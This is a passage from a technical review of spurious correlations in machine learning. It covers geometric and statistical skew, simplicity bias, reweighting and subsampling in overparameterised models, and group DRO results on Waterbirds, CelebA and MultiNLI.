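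The proof covers only linear classifiers. For neural networks, the researchers measured how far the weights moved from their starting values during training, and this distance also grew with the number of examples. They then looked for failures that the geometric argument would explain. In one test, they tinted about 99.9% of the training pictures of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, with no correlation between colour and label. Accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test picture was greenish.

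Their explanation is a less visible correlation. Each picture's blue and green channels are brighter and dimmer copies of the same image. Subtracting one channel from the other leaves a positive image in bluish pictures and a negative one in greenish pictures, each about 90% as strong as the original. A classifier can therefore recognise animals from that difference in nearly all the training data, but the difference has the opposite sign in the test data. The drop shrank when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

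### Statistical skew

The square has no geometric skew, yet gradient descent still gives weight to the spurious feature there. Gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin classifier only in the limit of infinite training, and in this case it converges very slowly.

When training starts from zero weights, every example has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and $2p - 1$ for the spurious one, where $p$ is the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If $p = 0.95$, the spurious weight moves 90% as far as the core weight. Later steps could correct this, but the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

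For the exponential loss $e^{-y(wx+vs)}$ and infinitely small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues give the weights at every time $t$ exactly:

$$w + v = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w - v = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

For $p = 0.95$, the formula gives these values:

| Training time $t$ | Core weight $w$ | Spurious weight $v$ | Ratio $v/w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
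| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight rises throughout training towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.47 here. It loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing. Reducing the ratio of spurious to core weight from 0.24 to 0.11 takes a thousand times as much training. With a weak correlation, $p = 0.6$, the ratio is 0.03 at $t = 1{,}000$.

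The classifier gets all four corners right throughout, so a reversed correlation alone causes no errors in this tiny task. At $t = 1{,}000$, it would make errors if the spurious feature were reversed and more than about four times as strong as in training.

One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks. It began with a balanced dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and once with one that disagreed. The agreeing images were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

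In the class of easy tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues study, linear models do not rely on the spurious feature when neither kind of skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other failures on harder tasks and in deep networks, including one that arises when the core feature is harder to compute.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary that classifies most accurately using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

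One experiment trained networks on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. It then tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values between examples, which removed any relation to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the 5-slab features at once hardly changed the network's scores. This held for three types of network, and for one of them it held even when the data had 249 complex features and only one simple one.

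The networks could learn the complex features, since networks trained on the same number of examples with the linear feature removed reached 100% accuracy. Simplicity is also relative. When the data had one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab one.

The researchers then weakened the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex 7-slab features still gave 100%. Six small networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help. This failure fits neither of D'Amour and colleagues' categories from the previous section, because using the complex features would have raised the ordinary test score. Ordinary training did not find that solution. Training accuracy was at least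 98.4%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple feature without learning the rule that explained them.

In a test with real images, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers. The digit had a slight advantage, since one of the networks scored only 95.4% when trained on photographs alone, but that small difference can hardly explain why the networks did not use the photograph at all.

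The paper also proves the effect for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. After a few training steps, the network has low error and relies almost entirely on the linear feature. A 3-slab feature has one class in the middle band and the other on both sides, so its average value is the same in both classes. Early gradient steps depend mostly on differences between the class averages, so they hardly change the 3-slab feature's weight.

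These results show that the preference for wide margins in linear models cannot explain the behaviour of deep networks in general. In the geometric-skew example, the linear classifier used the spurious feature because this gave a larger margin. Shah and colleagues' networks used the simple feature even though combining all the features would have given a much larger margin.

Shah and colleagues hypothesise, but do not show, that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of simplicity bias use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

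### How quickly the core feature emerges

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) followed the whole course of training and found that a network that has learned a shortcut usually still learns the core feature, but late. The slab experiments on their own could suggest that such a network never learns anything else.

The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. In most of the theory both features are parities, meaning each is the product of the values at its positions. A parity of more positions is harder to learn, because knowing only some of the positions gives no information about the product. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature matches the label with probability $\lambda$, where 0.5 means no correlation. The network trains on fresh examples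 throughout, so it cannot succeed by memorising them.

The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

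Part of the explanation is the size of the first gradients. From Qiu and colleagues' formulas, the initial pull towards a spurious parity of $s$ positions exceeds the pull towards a core parity of $c$ positions by a factor of roughly

$$(2\lambda - 1)\, n^{(c-s)/2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of positions. When the spurious feature is much simpler, this factor is enormous and the network learns that feature first. When the two are equally complex, the factor is below 1 and the core feature has the advantage.

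Once the network has learned the spurious feature, learning the core feature is delayed further, because the network predicts most examples correctly and those examples contribute little to the gradient. The researchers show that the gradient towards the core feature shrinks to a fraction $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its size without the correlation. The fraction is 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and 0.75 at $\lambda = 0.75$, but only 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. This steep fall as $\lambda$ approaches 1 is consistent with the threshold in the experiments, although the derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible while the rest has learned nothing.

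In these experiments, separate groups of neurons represented the two features. The neurons for the spurious feature persisted after the network had learned the core one, fading only when the correlation was weak (about 0.6). A network whose answers still depend on the spurious feature has therefore often learned the core one too. Retraining only the last layer makes use of this, as a later section explains.

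Networks do not always learn one feature before the other. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which are sums of products of increasing length that a network can learn one term at a time, and found that the network learned both features in parallel. They argue that common benchmarks, where the spurious feature is much simpler than the core one, give the misleading impression that learning happens in two separate phases.

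When training data are limited, as they usually are, a network may never learn a feature that it would otherwise learn late. Networks learned the core feature more slowly when a spurious one was present, and with small datasets this led to worse final performance. Limited data may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the complex features, since they could memorise the exceptions in a fixed training set. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

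### Feature strength in language models

Counting boundary pieces or string positions is impossible for a feature such as sarcasm or the language of a text, but it is possible to measure which features a model learns when several compete. An informal series of experiments did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 37 binary properties of text, including language, formality, the presence of code and whether the text contains a false claim.

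In one experiment, the training data consisted of Spanish code and English prose, so language and whether the text was code predicted the label equally well. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model classified them by language. The experiments covered 663 pairs of properties, each with the correlation in both directions.

Let $D_{AB}$ be the model's average preference, in log-odds, for following feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the missing combinations. A single number per feature was enough to predict most of the results:

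$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The strengths $s$ work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the outcome of a game. Strengths fitted to all pairs but one predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations. The strongest properties included ones that affect the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, while the weakest included lying and sycophancy.

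For probes there is a simple reason why strengths subtract. Suppose that feature $A$ shifts the average activation by $+a$ or $-a$, and feature $B$ by $+b$ or $-b$. The two training classes then lie at $a + b$ and $-(a + b)$, and a simple probe scores new text along the line between them. A text with the two features in conflict lies at $a - b$, and its score is proportional to

$$(a - b)\cdot(a + b) = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2.$$

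Networks learn the feature that shifts their activations more. Measurements on probes largely supported this, but activation shifts predicted fine-tuning results less well. A feature's strength also depends on the method, since the rankings from probes and from fine-tuning agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63).

The ratings have other limits. For some pairs of features, reversing the correlation changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones relied on mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones relied on confidence. Probes and fine-tuning also agreed less when six features competed instead of two. A human designed the experiments and wrote the report, but an AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely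 than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. The ratings are therefore a promising way to forecast shortcuts, but not an established law.

### When the spurious feature should dominate

All these accounts predict that a network will rely more on the spurious feature as its correlation with the label approaches 100%, and that a prominent, easily computed spurious feature will do more harm than a faint or complicated one. If the parity result carried over to Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, a network that had already learned the background would learn the bird at about a fifth of the normal speed.

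When one feature is much easier to learn than the other, every training run should produce the same shortcut. This is consistent with the collage experiments of Teney and colleagues, in which eight networks with different starting points all relied on the handwritten digit. When the two features are about equally strong, the outcome should depend more on chance. In the language-model experiments, retraining in these near-tied cases sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, and about 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

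Statistical and geometric skew lead to different predictions about adding data. Copying the rare examples, or giving them more weight, removes statistical skew but leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Collecting new rare examples, especially hard ones, also reduces geometric skew. In the language-model experiments, the number of added examples that contradicted the stronger feature mattered, but not their share of the training set. This fits the geometric explanation better, though the experiments were not designed to separate the two explanations.

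Longer training should reduce the reliance on the spurious feature that comes from statistical skew, but only at the logarithmic rate shown in the table above. It should not remove the reliance that comes from geometric skew, because in that case the classifier that training converges to also uses the spurious feature.

In regression, where the target is a number, a spurious feature can dominate for some values and do little harm for others. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks in which the background colour of a handwritten digit was associated with the answer in the same way. Failures on unusual combinations of colour and digit were almost all-or-nothing when the task was to identify the digit. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated digit, the error grew smoothly with the distance from the angles usual for that colour. Some rare combinations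 therefore remained easy, and counting the examples in each group would not have shown which.

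## Does adding parameters make reliance on spurious features worse?

Adding parameters can make a model rely more on a spurious feature, but the clearest evidence comes from training that gives extra weight to rare groups. With ordinary training, larger models have mostly done no worse on the group where accuracy is lowest, and larger pretrained models have sometimes done better. The harmful case shows why extra weighting, an obvious remedy, can stop working in a network that fits its training data perfectly.

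### Reweighting works for small models and fails for large ones

The remedy, called reweighting, divides the loss of each training example by $\hat p_g$, its group's share of the training set:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

All groups then have the same total weight. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Someone has to label the group of every training example, but the trained model can classify new pictures without group labels.

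Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes with this objective. For CelebA they used a ResNet-10, a small image network, and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and fitted a linear classifier to those features. Adding random features increased the number of parameters without giving the classifier new information about birds.

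| Dataset | Training | Worst-group test error, small model | Worst-group test error, overparameterised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Reweighted | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| CelebA | Ordinary (ERM) | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary (ERM) | About 44% | About 44% |

The two small reweighted models, a network of width 1 and a classifier with 90 random features, could not fit all their training data. Their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%. The large reweighted models had no training errors, but on test images from the worst group they did little or no better than models trained without reweighting. Average test error, however, fell as model size increased.

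The large models failed most often on blond men and on waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset. Sagawa and colleagues describe the large models as memorising these groups' training examples, fitting them through patterns that do not carry over to new pictures. The small models' results show that a model can learn a pattern that works for all four groups. A large model could have used the same pattern and memorised only the examples that did not fit it.

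### How many examples each solution has to memorise

To find out why large models don't do this, the researchers built an artificial dataset of 3,000 points with 200 coordinates each. Each of the 100 core coordinates is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100. Each of the 100 spurious coordinates is a second attribute, also +1 or −1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The attribute matches the label for 90% of the points.

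A model that must reach zero training error has fewer exceptions to memorise if it uses the spurious coordinates instead of the core ones. The average of a point's core coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 around the label, so its sign is wrong for about 16% of points, or some 480 of the 3,000. The average of its spurious coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the attribute, so its sign almost always matches the attribute and differs from the label only for the 300 minority points.

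With reweighting and random features, as on Waterbirds, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. The largest models' worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious coordinates with pure noise, increasing model size no longer did harm, and a large model did best.

The effect depended on the majority's share of the data and on how informative the spurious coordinates were compared with the core ones. When the attribute matched the label for only half the points, a model that relied on the attribute would have had to memorise the other half, and large models did better than all the small ones. Large models did worse than small ones only when the majority was large enough and the spurious coordinates were at least about as informative as the core ones.

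### The linear theorem

Sagawa and colleagues then proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Each example has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers. With $y$ for the label and $a$ for the spurious attribute,

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

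The noise numbers let the classifier memorise examples. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly at right angles, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and hardly any other's. Raising one score by $c$ this way adds about $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector.

With many more noise numbers than examples, the classifier can separate the training data perfectly. Logistic regression then converges to the minimum-norm classifier, the one with the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. This requirement is the same however much weight an example has in the loss, so reweighting does not change the final classifier.

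Suppose there are 200,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples, the spurious number has no noise, and the core number has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier with a spurious weight of 1 gives every majority example the required score without memorising anything. Each minority example gets a score of −1 and needs a correction of 2, which adds $4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared length. With 100 minority examples, the squared length is $1 + 400/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

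A classifier that uses only the core number has a different problem. Whatever weight it gives that number, many examples of both kinds fall short of the required score. Even with the best weight, the corrections cost about $0.46/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ per example on average, or roughly $92{,}000/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ in total. The spurious solution is far shorter because it has to memorise only the minority. In general, for some positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the two squared lengths satisfy

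$$\lVert w_{\text{use-spu}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{use-core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $n$ the number of all examples.

The minimum-norm classifier may combine both features, and the proof allows for this. Since it cannot be longer than the spurious solution, it can memorise at most one majority example in 200. But the core number is so noisy that a classifier with so little memorising must lean heavily on the spurious number to fit the rest of the majority. The theorem concludes that its worst-group error is at least 2/3, with high probability, under these conditions:

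- the minority is at most 1 example in 2,001, and has at least 100 examples;
- $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$, so the core number is noisy;
- $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \ln(100\, n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples, so the spurious number is very precise (a standard deviation of about 0.06 or less);
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/360{,}000$, and $N$ is sufficiently large.

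Without the noise features, the model cannot memorise the training data, and reweighting works. The paper proves that worst-group error is below 1/4 when the minority is exactly 1 in 2,001 examples, the core feature has a variance of 1, the spurious feature has no noise and data is unlimited. Balanced weights remove the correlation between attribute and label, so the best classifier ignores the attribute and gets about 16% of each group wrong.

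These conditions are much more extreme than those in the benchmarks. On Waterbirds, 1 training picture in 20 has the unusual background, and on CelebA about 1 in 117 is of a blond man. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism exists, and the simulation, with its 10% minority, is better evidence that it can operate in milder conditions. Sagawa and colleagues also caution that models trained on real data may instead rely on spurious features because the core feature is accurate but complicated, as in the slab experiments in the previous section.

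### Why discarding data worked better

If a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise too many majority examples, removing some of those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues used subsampling, randomly removing examples until every group was the size of the smallest, and trained on the rest without weighting them. Larger models then had lower error on average and on the worst group.

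In the linear example, with 100 majority and 100 minority examples left, the core solution now has the smaller norm. Its squared norm is only about $92/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while a solution with a spurious weight of 1 still has a squared norm of about $400/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, and no choice of spurious weight brings that below $200/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

On CelebA, a large network trained on the balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%). But subsampling more than doubled the large network's average error, from 4.6% with ordinary training to 11.1%. This was partly because the network had less data and perhaps also because it stopped using a cue that is usually right. Subsampling keeps only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training pictures and 224 of Waterbirds'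 4,795, and, like reweighting, it needs group labels.

Another option is to keep all the data but prevent the network from fitting them perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, so that even large networks made some training errors. Reweighting then worked much better, but average error rose. A small model still did best on CelebA and the artificial data, while larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds. Without reweighting, the stronger penalty did not help the worst group. The harm therefore depends more on fitting the rare examples perfectly, which extra parameters make easy, than on the number of parameters itself.

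*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a second explanation, which does not involve noise features. A maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes, so it depends on the most extreme examples. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1, and one class has 10,000 examples and the other 100. The most extreme of 10,000 draws typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. The boundary therefore moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class, and new examples of that class are misclassified more often. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples removes the shift.

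They prove a similar result for classes of equal size that contain groups of unequal size, where the imbalance tilts the boundary. In both cases the explanation depends on the tails of the distribution. If the feature is spread evenly between fixed limits, large and small samples have almost the same extremes, and discarding data makes no difference. The result also supports the cause Nagarajan and colleagues suspected for geometric skew.

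Developers often lack group labels but always have class labels, so they commonly balance only the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested three ways of doing so in pretrained networks that they fine-tuned until the training loss was very low: discarding examples of the larger class, drawing the smaller class more often, and giving it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with the two methods that keep all the data, and ended no better than with no balancing. The researchers think the networks overfitted the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, because its examples were drawn so often or weighted so heavily.

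Discarding examples from the larger class to balance the classes helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds because it affected their rare groups differently. Blond people are the smaller class in CelebA, so all 1,387 blond men stay and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and balancing cuts the rare landbirds on water from 184 pictures to about 56. A mixed method, which discards part of the larger class and samples the smaller one more often to make up the remaining difference, did better than all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

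These results extend the 2020 finding to much better networks, since giving rare examples more weight still fails when a pretrained network trains for long enough. The failure develops gradually, and stopping training early at a well-chosen point appeared to prevent it. However, choosing that point may require the group labels that class balancing was meant to avoid.

### Size without reweighting

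In the 2020 results from Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on rare groups only when training used reweighting. With ordinary training, worst-group error was poor at every size. The results are nonetheless sometimes taken as evidence that large models are worse on rare groups in general, and LaBonte and colleagues describe the harm as a result of ordinary training on unbalanced data.

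Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and started each from either pretrained or random weights. The tasks were Waterbirds, hair colour on CelebA, a second CelebA task in which earrings accompany lipstick, and MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which words such as "never" accompany contradiction. They trained every model until it fitted nearly all its training data.

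Worst-group error did not rise with model size in any of these series. It stayed about the same for networks that started from random weights. For pretrained networks, it fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the training objective. A small reweighted model does well on the worst group, so its performance there has room to fall as the model grows, while a small model with ordinary training already does badly on that group. Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Worst-group error fell at first, then stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features, fairly close to the 44% in the 2020 paper.

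Pretraining explains much of the remaining difference. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, every model used the same ResNet-18 features, and larger models only had more random combinations of them. A pretrained ResNet-152, by contrast, starts with features that a deeper network learned from many other images. The deeper network's extra parameters may make birds easier to recognise, whereas extra random features mainly make exceptions easier to memorise. Extra capacity alone was not enough, since networks that started from random weights did not improve with size.

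Even when adding parameters does no harm, worst-group accuracy can remain low. In a comparison with a method that uses group labels, Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for their own ordinary training of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA hair colour and 67.5% on MultiNLI. They recommend larger pretrained models only for developers who have no group labels.

A later theoretical result suggests why size alone changes so little in ordinary training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* measures reliance on the spurious feature with a thought experiment: take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an object from an unrelated picture, and see whether the output still goes with the label "boat". In symbols, the measure is

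$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, s),\ y\big),$$

where $s$ is the original spurious feature, $y$ the original label and $\tilde x$ the unrelated core feature.

If the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise, linear regression with more examples than inputs and no penalty on its weights has $\mathcal{C} = 0$ on average. A moderate penalty makes $\mathcal{C}$ positive, because spreading weight over correlated inputs keeps the weights small.

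The paper proves that a very wide random-feature model gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with such a penalty, even if nobody adds one. For $2d$ inputs, $n$ examples, $p$ parameters and an explicit penalty $\lambda$, the strength of the equivalent penalty is

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that computes the random features. The number of parameters appears only in the second term, which is zero when $\lambda = 0$. Once the model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, further parameters should therefore neither increase nor reduce its reliance on the spurious feature. This agrees with the flat results for networks that started from random weights, although the proof does not cover networks that learn their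 own features. With a function that was almost linear, the reliance nearly disappeared in the paper's experiments, so the amount depends on the design of the model as well as on the data.

### Larger pretrained models

LaBonte and colleagues conclude that making pretrained models larger generally improves worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. Without it, a larger model can do worse. Earlier results from Pham and colleagues partly fit this. Their larger pretrained models improved on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, but not on CelebA, where they are very unequal. However, the larger models also improved on Waterbirds, even though landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. LaBonte and colleagues also found that, within each class, the network's features vary more along their main direction for the minority group than for the majority group,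 which they suggest as a possible source of the errors that remain after class balancing.

Many developers now use pretrained image-text models without fine-tuning. In zero-shot classification, such a model compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and picks the closest. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model.

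| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more or better data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model was better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst CelebA group it was worse 16 times, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars the average change was −4.2 points, but the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Individual changes were large and went both ways, so a developer could not have predicted the worst-group result from the size of the model. In one family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the first increase in size and recovered to 50.4% with the next, while in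 another it rose from 52.8% to 79.2% and then fell to 58.4%.

Larger models made better use of context. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 on UrbanCars pictures where the background and the second object both matched the car, and 0.16 where neither did. The exact figures depend on the captions. With another set, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05, but the relation still became weaker from ImageNet to CelebA to UrbanCars.

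The training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than parameter count did. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two averages come from different sets of models, so differences in design may contribute. In comparisons that held the design fixed, larger and filtered collections also tended to give better results. More data without filtering did not always help. Models trained on 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs averaged 60.8% on UrbanCars, slightly below the 62.0% for models trained on a billion pairs from the same source.

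These experiments test a different question from those of 2020 because they used models that had not been fine-tuned on the unbalanced dataset. Whether a model is fine-tuned on that dataset seems to matter more than its size. All the models in the size comparisons scored between about 79% and 88% on the worst CelebA group, far above the 41.1% of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA with ordinary training in 2019. For a task that captions can describe, a developer may therefore avoid much of the harm by not training on the unbalanced data.

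Zero-shot classification is less reliable on pictures unlike ordinary web images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods, including zero-shot classification with models such as CLIP and the chatbot-style LLaVA. These models did well on simple datasets even under distribution shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones. The comparison included wildlife camera photos, satellite images and the Camelyon17 tumour slides.

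There is less evidence for language models, and it concerns small ones. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained versions of BERT did better on the worst group, but better pretraining does not guarantee an improvement. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on CivilComments gave a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design and more extensive pretraining. Retraining only the last layer with the groups balanced raised these scores to 70.7% and 72.1%. RoBERTa's features were at least as useful as BERT's for the rare groups, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made good use of them.

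## Which training methods reduce the harm on benchmarks?

Several training methods raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA to about 90%, compared with 41% to 75% for ordinary training. Nearly all of them need examples with group labels, which record the spurious feature as well as the answer. Without group labels, or on natural shifts such as data from a new hospital, most of these methods do little better than well-tuned ordinary training, and some do worse.

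### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Reweighting, discussed in the previous section, gives every group the same total weight throughout training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps changing the weights, raising them for groups where the model's loss is high. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

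where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Like worst-group accuracy, this measure limits how badly a model can do when the proportions of the groups change.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on two groups, and another has 0.45 on both. Weighting the groups equally favours the first model, whose mean loss is 0.40 against 0.45. Group DRO favours the second, because its highest loss is 0.45, against 0.6 for the first.

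In the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training (ERM) under three settings: the standard penalty on large weights, a much stronger penalty, and the standard penalty with training stopped early.

| Dataset | Setting | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
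| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

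With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so it already nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss.

The large gains came when the researchers kept the networks from fitting all the training data, by raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. With ordinary training, the resulting errors fell on the rare groups, and accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% even on the training data. With group DRO it was 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new pictures. The stronger penalty did not help the language model on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

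Accuracy still drops more from training to testing for small groups. Under the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is tuned. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to fit the small group more closely.

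Like reweighting, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the spurious feature before training.

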